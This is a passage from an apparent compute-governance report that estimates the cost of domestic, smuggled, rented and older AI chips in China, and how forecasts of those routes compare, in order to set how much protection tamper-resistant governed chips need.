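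Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for nearly nine training runs of the size that O'Gara and colleagues consider typical at the frontier. Analysts often compare Huawei's output with Nvidia's, and Epoch finds that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. That comparison helps to show which country will have more AI, but it has little bearing on tampering, because an attacker needs a certain number of chips however many Nvidia sells elsewhere.

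### Domestic prices against smuggled Nvidia chips

The price of the 950DT, Huawei's most advanced chip, rose particularly fast. Mint reports that Huawei raised the chip's indicated price by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan. The German article *Huawei-Aktie* (2026), citing Bloomberg's source, reports an increase of about 60% in three months, to roughly the price of Nvidia's B200.

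The table converts autumn 2026 prices to dollars per H100-equivalent. The Nvidia prices are the Chinese market prices given earlier. Epoch rates the Ascend 950 at about half an H100, and its totals imply about 0.8 of an H100 for the 910C. The B300's rating depends on the type of arithmetic.

| Chip | Price per chip | H100-equivalents | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | $16,400 | 0.8 | $20,500 |
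| Ascend 950PR | $12,000 | 0.5 | $24,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | $37,300 | 0.5 | $75,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | $65,000 to $112,000 | 1 | $65,000 to $112,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | $375,000 to $425,000 | 2.5 to 3.4 | $110,000 to $170,000 |

Per unit of compute, the 910C and 950PR look much cheaper than Nvidia's chips, but the 950DT costs about as much as an H200. These differences partly depend on the measure. Per unit of memory bandwidth, which often matters more than compute for running models, the 950DT costs less than twice as much as the 910C. Most of the Nvidia prices also include a share of a complete server, while the Huawei prices are for single cards.

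Software also narrows the gap. DeepSeek's tests, which CSIS cites, found that a 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance when running models, which would raise the 910C's price to about $27,000 per H100-equivalent. Training is harder. Epoch recounts that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Running models on Huawei's chips has since become easier. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for them before releasing it in April 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba and Tencent were offering it within hours. Domestic chips are therefore a realistic alternative for an attacker who wants to run models, but a doubtful one for training a frontier model.

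Some buyers pay $65,000 for an H200 when $20,500 buys the same compute from Huawei, most likely because they can't get as many Huawei chips as they want at that price. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* (2026), DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data centre, which is half the number of 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei's revenue forecast suggests that favoured customers also pay less. In May the company expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, or only $8,000 for each of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch's estimate. The forecast was based on orders already placed, so later sales could raise it.

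The domestic route is probably the cheapest for a company with an allocation of Huawei chips, but other companies still have to pay for imported chips.

### The stocks behind the 2025 and 2026 chips

Until recently, much of China's "domestic" output contained foreign parts that Chinese companies had stockpiled. Huawei used shell companies to order processor dies from TSMC, in breach of US export controls. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC made more than 2 million of them, while Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million. A January 2025 US rule was meant to close that route by restricting who may order advanced chips.

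Chinese companies had also bought large quantities of HBM. The US announced controls on it on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline, and that China acquired 13 million in all, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by June 2026. No public source confirms that this happened. Epoch assumes in its model that Huawei will use up the rest of its stored dies and memory during 2026.

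Patel and colleagues' own production figures allow a rough check. Huawei shipped 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly an older model with one die, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two. Those chips contain about 2 million working dies. If a quarter of the chips failed in packaging, Huawei used about 2.6 million dies. If TSMC had supplied all of them, 300,000 TSMC dies would have been left at the start of 2026. Epoch's estimate of 430,000 910Cs in 2026 requires at least 860,000, so that stock would have run out early in the year. But SMIC made some of the earlier dies, so the TSMC dies could have lasted longer, possibly past June. They were probably nearly used up by the end of 2026.

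The exact date matters less now that SMIC can replace the dies, but Chinese companies can't yet replace the memory in the same quantity. Chips with imported or smuggled HBM account for about 385,000 of Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026.

Epoch also models what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, which comes to about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and just under 1 million in 2028. Growth at a constant rate between those figures would give about 340,000 in 2027. Another 750,000 950PRs would add 375,000, for a total of roughly 715,000, about a fifth less than the 2026 total. Huawei's output could therefore fall in 2027 even as Chinese memory production nearly tripled, unless it smuggled more HBM or made more 950PRs.

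Prices could change in the same way. The 910C costs about $20,500 per H100-equivalent, and Huawei makes it with memory that Chinese companies largely bought before the controls. The 950DT, which has to use scarce new memory, costs $75,000. Part of the gap comes from the 950DT's newer design and faster memory. Still, a ten-year projection that starts from the 910C's 2026 price would rely on a price Huawei may not be able to maintain.

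### Small output or a rapid ramp

IFP argues that advanced chips will stay scarce in China. It estimates that the US and its partners had 35 to 38 times as much advanced processor capacity as China in 2025, after adjusting for quality, and would make 70 times as much HBM in 2026. It therefore recommends banning sales to China of the older lithography machines that SMIC uses. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) is also sceptical of China's progress. It calculates that even if Huawei made 4 million chips in 2027, they would provide only 2% of Nvidia's computing power. Four million chips would still be a very large supply for domestic buyers, though CFR chose that figure as an aggressive assumption.

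SemiAnalysis, which is often cited for the opposite view, makes its forecast of a rapid increase in production conditional on memory supply. Patel and colleagues calculated that SMIC could support more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if Huawei had enough HBM. Without new foreign supplies, they expected Chinese HBM to be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. IFP's figure was 275,000. SemiAnalysis and IFP agree about memory in 2026 and disagree mainly about whether processor capacity would limit output once China had more memory.

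Forecasts published in 2026 mostly put the turning point near the end of the decade. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM capacity to reach 55,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch worked through an optimistic case for 2030 in which China processes 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, up to 20 times its 2026 output. Chinese chipmakers aim to process more than 500,000 advanced processor wafers a month by 2030, up from about 30,000 in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by World Journal. Liang expects the capacity shortage to ease substantially within about five years. The same report quotes Bernstein's forecast that China will still be far behind the US in 2030.

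*Escape Velocity* (2026), by the technology research firm Futurum, argues that China's HBM gap is "one cycle, not one decade" because CXMT is already shipping HBM3E-class memory and plans the next type for 2027. The November evidence of low yields and sample shipments suggests this is at least a year early, but it doesn't rule out rapid improvement afterwards. CXMT is building a fab in Shanghai with HBM lines, due to reach volume production in 2027, and a separate plant there to package the stacks.

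CXMT has the money to expand, with a net profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But that profit comes from ordinary memory, which is also scarce, and CXMT's gross margin in the first half of the year was about 85%. Moving wafers to HBM, at a 25% yield, would mean giving up some of those sales, so CXMT may convert its lines slowly without pressure or subsidy from Beijing. HBM would look more attractive if ordinary memory prices fell, and Futurum expects the memory market to turn in 2028.

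Huawei's roadmap is another reason to expect cheaper compute. The Straits Times reports that Huawei has brought its next chip, the 960DT, forward from late 2027 to the first quarter, and plans further generations in 2028 and 2029. It says each generation will have about twice the computing power of the last, so the price of compute would roughly halve each time if the price of a chip stayed the same. Huawei may find it hard to hold that price, though, because Epoch expects SMIC's next process to fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area, and most of the improvement therefore has to come from using more silicon per chip. Doubling the silicon doubles the wafer area needed, so the production cost per unit of compute would fall only if yields improved or each unit needed less memory.

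### Three paths for the yearly cost

The paths below are judgements based on this evidence, not published forecasts. They start from the 950DT because it is the domestic chip that has enough fast memory to stand in for a good Nvidia chip and doesn't depend on the old stock. Its price of $75,000 per H100-equivalent, spread over the six-year service life used earlier, comes to about $12,400 a year before electricity.

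- Low path: Huawei delivers each generation on time and keeps the price of a chip at its 2026 level, so the cost of compute halves in 2027, 2028 and 2029. This requires Chinese HBM to reach good yields quickly.
- Middle path: the end of the imported memory cancels out the benefit of the new chip in 2027. From 2028, chips double in speed every year and rise in price by half, so the cost falls by a quarter a year.
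- High path: memory stays scarce and tighter equipment controls slow the expansion. The cost rises by half in 2027, stays there in 2028, and then falls by 15% a year as new memory fabs open.

| Yearly cost per H100-equivalent | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low path | $12,400 | $6,200 | $3,100 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Middle path | $12,400 | $12,400 | $9,300 | $7,000 | $5,200 |
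| High path | $12,400 | $18,600 | $18,600 | $15,800 | $13,400 |

The high path peaks at roughly the one-year rent of an H100 in China in October 2026. If imported compute becomes more expensive, sellers of scarce domestic chips could charge more than that. The low path is possible, but it requires several things to go right at once, including higher memory yields, which were still 20% to 30% in November. The middle path seems the most likely, though there is little evidence for any cost after 2028.

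These costs assume the buyer pays the 950DT's indicated price. As long as Huawei can supply 910Cs, a company that can get them at $20,500 per H100-equivalent pays about $3,400 a year, which is close to the low path's cost for 2028.

Suppose a governed chip goes on sale in 2028, lasts six years and does the work of one H100. If domestic compute were the cheapest route and its cost stayed at its 2030 level from then on, the chip's replacement value, excluding electricity, would be about $11,000 on the low path, $37,000 on the middle path and $88,000 on the high path.

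## What happens as older unprotected chips wear out?

The unprotected chips in use today will keep working after governed chips reach the market, and an attacker who can buy enough of them has little reason to tamper. China will probably hold unprotected chips equivalent to about 3 million H100s at the start of 2028, when governed chips go on sale in the middle case used earlier. Wear and scrapping could remove from a quarter to more than four-fifths of that stock over the following six years. Over the same period, the compute an ambitious attacker wants will probably grow.

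### How many unprotected chips there are

Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Its quarterly figures show that Nvidia sold about 900,000 A100s from early 2022 to the end of 2023. These amount to only about 280,000 H100-equivalents, because an A100 does less than a third of an H100's work. By October 2025 Nvidia had also sold an estimated 4.3 million H100s and H200s and 2.5 million Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300), not counting the weaker versions it made for China. Nvidia's chief executive gave round figures of 4 million and 3 million, respectively. Each Blackwell chip equals about two and a half H100s, so the Blackwell chips already held more compute than Nvidia's older generations together.

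The table gives the stock inside China through 2025, from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*.

| Chips in China | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| A100, legally imported | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 and H800, made for China | 238,000 | 155,000 |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD chips | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Huawei 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 |
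| Huawei 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Other Chinese chips | 1,195,000 | 204,000 |

These add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, half of them in Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk adds 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad, for a total of 2.8 million (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million). A colleague independently reached nearly the same total by working backwards from the compute needed to train and run China's models. The rented chips don't belong in the stock, because they are in other countries and the supplier can cut off access. Using Epoch's higher median for smuggling raises the stock inside China to about 2 million.

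An official Chinese figure gives a loose check. A reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article cites a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, or about half as many if it is for 8-bit.

H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed, so they understate how useful the H20 is. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to about 15% of an H200's but gave it fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running models. For that purpose, China's 1.5 million H20s could be more useful than everything else in the table combined.

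### How fast the stock shrinks

Neither Epoch nor ChinaTalk subtracts dead chips from its totals, so the calculation needs its own loss rates. Three cover most of the plausible range:

- 5% a year. The H100 faults that Meta recorded come to about 11% of chips a year, and many faults don't destroy the chip. This case assumes that about half do, and that owners sell the chips they no longer want instead of scrapping them.
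- 15% a year. This matches an average life of about six years, the top of the three-to-six-year range that Epoch AI considers likely.
- 28% a year. This matches an average life of three years, the bottom of that range.

The slowest wear-out rate deserves more weight than the accounting evidence would suggest, because a cloud company that retires its A100s after five years may sell them, which adds to the supply attackers can buy. Smuggled chips may fail sooner than the rest, since Nvidia wouldn't service a large cluster of them.

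If 15% of chips wear out each year, the 2 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025 would shrink to about 1.4 million by the start of 2028. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 and the rough earlier figure for 2027 would bring the total to about 2.9 million. The table starts from a round 3 million, which is probably low because it leaves out imports after 2025 and new chips from Huawei's rivals. Chinese chips made from 2028 onwards belong to the domestic route.

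| Start of year | 5% lost a year | 15% lost a year | 28% lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 3.0 million | 3.0 million | 3.0 million |
| 2030 | 2.7 million | 2.2 million | 1.6 million |
| 2032 | 2.4 million | 1.6 million | 0.8 million |
| 2034 | 2.2 million | 1.1 million | 0.4 million |

Constant rates are a simplification. About half of the starting stock would be less than two years old, so real losses would probably be lighter at first and heavier later.

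Unprotected chips from the rest of the world could also refill China's stock. Epoch AI finds that the world's total AI compute has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, which implies that some 14 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were sold that year. If sales keep growing at the recent rate of 2.5 times a year, the world will hold about 140 million unprotected H100-equivalents by the start of 2028. If 1% of those leaked into China, they would replace all the compute lost over four years in the 15% case. At that growth rate, each year's delay in introducing governed chips would add more unprotected compute than all the previous years combined.

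### How much of an attacker's needs the stock would cover

An attacker who wants 10,000 H100-equivalents would find at least 40 times that many in every cell of the table. An attacker trying to keep up with the leading AI companies would need far more, and the amount has been growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. By then OpenAI had nearly as much compute as the whole stock inside China.

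The next table uses a smaller target, a single frontier training run. O'Gara and colleagues consider 100,000 H100s typical for such a run. The table uses that figure for the end of 2025 and increases it each year by a factor of either 2.5, the recent growth in chip sales, or 1.5, which is an assumption. The stock of unprotected chips falls by 15% a year.

| Start of year | Run, 1.5 times a year | Stock as a share of the run | Run, 2.5 times a year | Stock as a share of the run |
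|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 225,000 | 1,300% | 625,000 | 480% |
| 2030 | 506,000 | 430% | 3.9 million | 55% |
| 2032 | 1.1 million | 140% | 24 million | 6% |
| 2034 | 2.6 million | 44% | 153 million | 0.7% |

At all three loss rates, the stock falls short of one run by 2030 on the faster path and by 2034 on the slower path. Demand growth therefore matters much more than how long old chips last. After eight years of growth at 2.5 times a year, a single run would need more than seven times all the compute sold by the end of 2025, which is hard to believe. Petrie and Aarne doubt that the trend will last past 2030, because AI would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity production.

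The shares also assume that the attacker could buy every chip in the country. If owners would sell only a tenth of them, even the slow-growing attacker would run short by 2030.

Old chips also fall behind for attackers who want to run models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute grew 2.6 times. The lead of newer chips is growing fastest on this work, so old chips would become inadequate sooner for an attacker who wants to match what others can run.

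### Why a smaller stock doesn't simply mean dearer compute

As older chips wear out, the remaining ones should become more expensive. But prices can also rise for other reasons. A100 servers tripled in price in the months to June 2026, from about $11,300 to about $34,000 per H100-equivalent, while the number of A100s in China can hardly have changed. Over three remaining years of use, that raises the cost from $3,800 to $11,300 a year. At the higher price, chips with only two years left would cost $17,000 a year.

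Old chips also use more electricity for the same work. Based on Epoch AI's figures, an A100 draws about 1,270 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with 910 for Huawei's 910C and 700 for the H100. A whole data centre uses roughly twice its chips' rated power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity costs about $1,800 per H100-equivalent on A100s, $1,300 on 910Cs and $1,000 on H100s.

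The extra electricity that old chips use costs too little to push them out of use in China. On the low path for domestic compute, which most favours replacement, a new Huawei chip would cost $1,600 a year per H100-equivalent in 2030. If it used as much power as a 910C, the total with electricity would be about $2,900, compared with $1,800 to keep an A100 running. Electricity would have to cost about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour before replacing the A100 saved money.

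Where newer chips are scarce, owners also keep their older ones longer. This slows the fall in the stock of unprotected chips but leaves fewer for sale, so the effect depends on who the attacker is. A company that already owns thousands of A100s can keep using them for little more than the cost of power, so it has only a weak reason to tamper with governed chips. A newcomer has to outbid that company for its A100s, and may find it cheaper to break the protection on a governed chip.

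### Counting, recalling and retrofitting old chips

A government could also try to bring the old chips under control. Aarne and Petrie propose this as part of an international agreement in which new data-centre chips carry built-in controls. It would start with a census, drawing on chipmakers' sales records and any government registries. Inspectors would then make random visits to check that registered owners still had their chips and hadn't added them to powerful unregistered clusters. The register would also cover data centres, chip factories and some of the equipment in them. Aarne and Petrie hope owners would send back some of the registered chips for retrofitting, but they don't estimate how many.

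Petrie and Aarne suggest retrofitting existing chips by plugging a separate security processor into a spare slot in the server, or by replacing a part that already handles the chip's network traffic or management. New firmware could also make an existing chip require periodic authorisation, but the manufacturer would have to sign the firmware. Unless the retrofit came with a strong enclosure, its controls would probably be cheaper to bypass than controls built into a chip's own circuitry.

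A recall also mostly recovers chips from companies that would have obeyed the rules anyway, because anyone planning to misuse a chip has a strong reason not to register it.

### Could the missing compute fall to the level of consumer chips?

Aarne and Petrie accept that no census would be complete. Governments could pressure companies to falsify records, and nobody could prove that a country had no secret data centre. They still think the compute left uncounted could probably fall to a level comparable with other marginal sources, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) people buy for gaming.

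Aarne and Petrie would exempt gaming chips from the controls. The best ones aren't dramatically less powerful for AI than data-centre chips, but they expect that there are too few for anyone to build up a large stockpile, and that anyone buying a large share would be noticed. Recalling the chips already in people's homes would be impractical. As a precaution, Aarne and Petrie suggest a small tax on high-speed networking or on the ability to run arbitrary software, so that most consumer devices would be as limited as a games console. Small users would still have enough compute to run or adjust a model. With this exemption, someone who wants the equivalent of a few dozen H100s may never need to break a governed chip.

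The claim about the census is hard to test exactly because Aarne and Petrie don't give a number for consumer GPUs, but data on who owns the big chips supports it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies hold over 70% of the world's AI compute. Epoch's median estimate for smuggling is only about 3% of the world total, so a census that missed all the smuggled chips and nothing else would be about 97% complete.

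But all of the missing 3% is in China, and it would be enough for six frontier training runs of typical size. Like Megaspeed's chips, it went missing from a market where chipmakers and exporters already had to keep records.

Public records show very little of the illicit chip trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched procurement and trade records and found 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the true volume. They come to less than 1% of what prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case alone. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This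 gap in the customs data suggests that over $3 billion of chips were diverted, but it doesn't show where they are.

This kind of smuggling happened without China's cooperation, but Aarne and Petrie have in mind an agreement that China might join. If China registered the chips on its territory, most of the smuggled ones could reappear in the count. If it didn't, their claim looks too optimistic by hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, unless consumer GPUs are a much larger source than they expect.

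### Why later governed chips may need stronger protection

The first governed chips will go on sale when unprotected ones are most plentiful relative to what attackers want, so the incentive to tamper with them should be weak. Suppose, with invented prices, that older chips provide compute for a net $6,000 a year per H100-equivalent until the end of 2031. After that they run short, and the next-cheapest route costs $12,000. A governed chip that does the work of one H100 and lasts six years then has these replacement values, without discounting:

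- Sold at the start of 2028: $48,000, from four cheap years and two expensive ones.
- Sold at the start of 2031: $66,000, from one cheap year and five expensive ones.
- Sold at the start of 2032: $72,000, with no cheap years left.

As on the earlier rising path, the last chips sold set the first design's required break cost, here $66,000. A second design that replaced it in 2032 would need a break cost 1.5 times what the first chips needed.

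If a recall removed enough old chips to bring the shortage forward to 2030, the replacement value of the first governed chips would rise from $48,000 to $60,000. That would make tampering more attractive, so a government that plans a recall should tell chip designers before they finalize the design.

Cheap domestic chips could cancel the whole effect. If their cost, including electricity, followed the middle path down to $5,200 a year in 2030 and stayed there, and if anyone could buy as many as they wanted, the old chips would no longer set the price. A governed chip sold in 2028 would have a replacement value of about $33,000 and one sold in 2032 about $31,000, so the later generation would need slightly less protection.

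## How can the future cheapest route be forecast?

An attacker can wait and take whichever route turns out cheapest. The lowest of the forecast costs is therefore too high an estimate of what the attacker will pay, even if each forecast is right on average.

Suppose two routes to one chip's worth of compute will each cost either $8,000 or $12,000 a year, with equal and independent chances. Each costs $10,000 on average. The cheaper route costs $12,000 only if both turn out expensive, which is one of four equally likely outcomes. In the other three it costs $8,000, so the cheaper route averages $9,000.

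If a single event, such as a change in export rules, decides both prices, they are always high together or low together. The second route then saves the attacker nothing, and the cheapest route averages $10,000. If the two prices always moved in opposite directions, one route would always be cheap, and the average would be $8,000. Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always together). In this example, the average price of the cheapest route is $9,000 plus $1,000 times the correlation.

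Designers also need to know how often all the routes are expensive at once, because that is when a freed chip is worth most. In the example, this happens a quarter of the time if the routes' prices are independent and half the time if they move together.

A forecaster therefore has to work through one possible future at a time. This means estimating the cost of every route in each year, taking the lowest cost for that year, and adding up the years as in the earlier calculation of replacement value. Averaging across futures makes sense only after these steps.

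### Which routes move together

In 2026 nearly every route got more expensive at once, from smuggled B300s and H200s to old A100s and Huawei's best chip. Growing demand in China and a worldwide memory shortage, which affects Chinese and American chips alike, raised all of these prices. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that Huawei blamed a shortage of components for its price rise. One year is a small sample, but it suggests that the routes' prices tend to rise and fall together over short periods.

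Some government decisions also affect several routes at once. The National Law Review describes how tighter US rules on chip sales to China pushed demand towards rented compute in neighbouring countries. The November 2026 rule covers those rentals too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the US. The first four were among ten countries that Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, named as the most likely transit points for smugglers. If BIS enforces the rule strictly, renting and smuggling should both become more expensive.

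The link between imports and domestic production is harder to establish, because there are plausible arguments both ways. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that keeping American chips out of China benefits Chinese competitors. If so, looser import rules would slow domestic investment by taking customers away from Huawei. Market shares fit this argument. Before the controls, Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In 2025 it shipped 55% of the AI cards sold there and Chinese companies shipped 41%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. The first figure measures compute and the others count cards, but the shift is large. Beijing was also pressing companies to buy Chinese chips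 at the time, so the shift can't all be due to US controls.

Patel and colleagues argue that imports don't slow China's drive for self-sufficiency, which began before the controls, and only fill the gap until domestic production is ready. Beijing's behaviour in 2026 mostly supports them. It kept out most of the H200s that Washington had approved. Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August under case-by-case import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company's US licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. A government that rations imports like this can protect its own chipmakers' sales however loose the American rules are.

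Looser rules on components could even speed up domestic production. Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks China asked Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, but not those on lithography tools or on orders from TSMC. If Washington agreed, Huawei could make more chips, and the domestic and imported routes could get cheaper at the same time.

Tighter enforcement sends some buyers to domestic chips, though the evidence for this is mostly opinion. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* quotes a Chinese analyst who predicts that a long halt in H200 shipments will speed the switch, because companies that had planned to run models on H200s need a replacement. Although Global Times is a state newspaper with a reason to present US controls as self-defeating, the mechanism is plausible. Extra orders raise Huawei's prices while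 output is limited, but over several years they probably lower prices by helping to pay for new factories. Both effects could occur during the six-year service life of a governed chip sold in 2028.

### Matching the method to the route

Factories take years to build, while a government can change an import rule overnight. No single method suits both.

| Route | Main method | What it needs | How it usually fails |
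|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | Capacity and yield calculation | Wafers, yields, memory supply, chip designs | The maker changes the design or finds other inputs |
| Licensed imports and rented compute | Policy scenarios | The positions of both governments and the seller | Someone makes a decision that no scenario included |
| Smuggled chips | Simulation within each policy scenario | Ranges for dealers, volumes and detection rates | The true value lies outside the ranges |
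| Older unprotected chips | Trend extrapolation | Stock, loss rates, resale prices | Demand jumps |

**Trend extrapolation** assumes that a quantity will keep changing at its recent rate. It works best for quantities that change slowly for physical reasons, such as the number of old chips still running, and badly for prices in a shortage. If B300 server prices rose fivefold for a second year, one server would cost at least 100 million yuan by late 2027, far more than its compute could be worth to almost anyone.

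Company roadmaps are another kind of trend. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that Huawei's next Ascend series is running three quarters ahead of schedule. A roadmap covers only speed and launch dates, so the forecaster still has to estimate how many chips Huawei can make and what it will charge.

**Capacity and yield calculations** estimate chip output from the supply of inputs. Huawei's 910C needs two processor dies and, by Patel and colleagues' count, eight stacks of memory, and whichever runs out first limits output. Patel and colleagues estimated that the Chinese memory maker CXMT could produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 chips before packaging losses.

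The method works because much of the next two years' capacity already exists or is under construction. But companies can reallocate capacity faster than they can build it. Patel and colleagues put CXMT's total capacity in September 2025 at a little over 250,000 wafers a month, and calculated that less than half of China's memory wafers could yield tens of millions of stacks. Even 20 million would be enough for 2.5 million 910Cs, ten times as many. CXMT didn't yet have the equipment to convert its lines, so a forecaster has to judge how fast it will buy that equipment and how willing it is to give up ordinary memory sales. The calculation gives a quantity and a production cost, but the price can be much higher, as Huawei's buyers found in 2026.

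**Simulation** handles inputs that nobody knows precisely. A computer picks a random value for each input from a plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of outcomes. Epoch AI estimated smuggling this way and faced the same problem as in the two-route example. It split 2025 into the periods before, during and after the H20 ban. If it had drawn each period's volume independently, high and low draws would have cancelled out and made the yearly total look more certain than it was, so Epoch applied one shared random shock to all three periods.

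A simulation of several routes also needs to include shocks that affect more than one route. Suppose that imported compute in 2030 will cost $6,000 a year per H100-equivalent under loose export rules and $20,000 under tight ones, with a 60% chance of tight rules. Suppose also that domestic compute will follow the low, middle or high path described earlier, at $1,600, $5,200 or $13,400 a year, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. If the two routes are independent, the cheapest one averages about $5,600, with a 15% chance of costing more than $10,000. But the high path depends partly on tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and a government that restricts chip sales is also likely to impose those. If the high path occurs only under tight rules, and each route's own forecast stays the same, the average rises to about $6,400 and the chance of exceeding $10,000 rises to 25%.

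Simulation can't make up for missing data. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, a thirteenfold range. ChinaTalk considers its estimate of China's total compute accurate only to within an order of magnitude, because little is known about rentals and smuggling. When today's quantities are this uncertain, a simulation of 2030 mostly reflects the ranges its author chose.

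**Policy scenarios** describe a few possible combinations of rules and estimate the cost of every route under each. For licensed imports, they have to cover at least whether the US allows the sale, whether China allows the import, and whether the manufacturer ships the chips. If each is 70% likely and independent of the others, the chance that licensed chips arrive is about 34%. Scenarios that covered only whether the US allows sales would have missed what happened to the H200 in 2026.

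Even a good list needs frequent updating. BIS released its rental rule on 16 November 2026, and a day later Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. Nvidia's board removed and then reinstated Huang the same month. On the day Nvidia announced his return, the Commerce Department moved to blacklist Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia's Jensen Huang comeback doesn't end 'malicious' risks from US*, though a forecaster might have read the return of the best-known critic of chip controls as a sign of looser policy. The main weakness of scenarios is that their probabilities are mostly judgement.

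**Expert forecasts** are plentiful but often don't predict which route will be cheapest. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to hold 86% of China's AI chip market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025, according to Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*. They could reach that share with cheap chips or with expensive ones that buyers have no choice but to accept. Definitions also differ. In April 2026, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology research firm, forecast that Chinese companies would ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips that year, up 136%. This implies about 900,000 in 2025, while IDC counted 1.65 million cards from Chinese companies that year. The most likely reason for the gap is that DIGITIMES counts only high-end chips for cloud data centres.

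The price of long leases is the closest thing to a market forecast. The Chinese H100 rents quoted earlier implied that tenants and owners expected rents to fall by only about 7% a year. That figure is more credible than a survey because people who sign such leases have money at stake. But few leases run longer than five years, and the H100 rents predate the November rule.

### How forecasts made before 2026 turned out

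In October 2023 Chinese customers were already buying small numbers of smuggled chips. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) expected larger, more organised operations to follow, and estimated that smugglers could move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried. Grunewald and Aird, whose earlier work the CNAS paper summarised, also assumed a deliberate large-scale effort, with no new measures against it. Their central forecast was 5,500 chips in 2025, with a 95% interval from 150 to 200,000.

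Forecasts of Huawei's 2025 output also varied. US officials estimated that it could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips. Epoch AI's article on Chinese compute cited a reported target of 400,000. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues dismissed the 200,000 figure and forecast 805,000. They also expected output to fall in 2026 unless Huawei got more foreign memory.

| Forecast | Predicted | Later estimate | Error |
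|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023: chips smuggled per year | Thousands to tens of thousands | 280,000 in 2025 | About 3 times too low, or more |
| Grunewald and Aird, 2023: chips smuggled in 2025 | 5,500 | 280,000 | About 50 times too low |
| US officials, 2025: Huawei's 2025 output | At most 200,000 | 812,000 | 4 times too low |
| Reported target, 2025: Huawei's 2025 output | 400,000 | 812,000 | 2 times too low |
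| Patel and colleagues, 2025: Huawei's 2025 output | 805,000 | 812,000 | 1% too low |
| Patel and colleagues, 2025: Huawei's 2026 output without new foreign memory | 250,000 to 300,000 | 1.5 million | At least 5 times too low |

The smuggling outcomes are Epoch's estimates, and its range for 2025 is 110,000 to 751,000 chips. Epoch also modelled part of its estimate on later CNAS work that Grunewald co-wrote, so the outcome isn't fully independent of the forecasters. But Grunewald and Aird's central forecast for 2025 was almost certainly too low. The Financial Times investigation described earlier documented about 24,000 smuggled chips in three months of 2025, over four times their forecast for the whole year.

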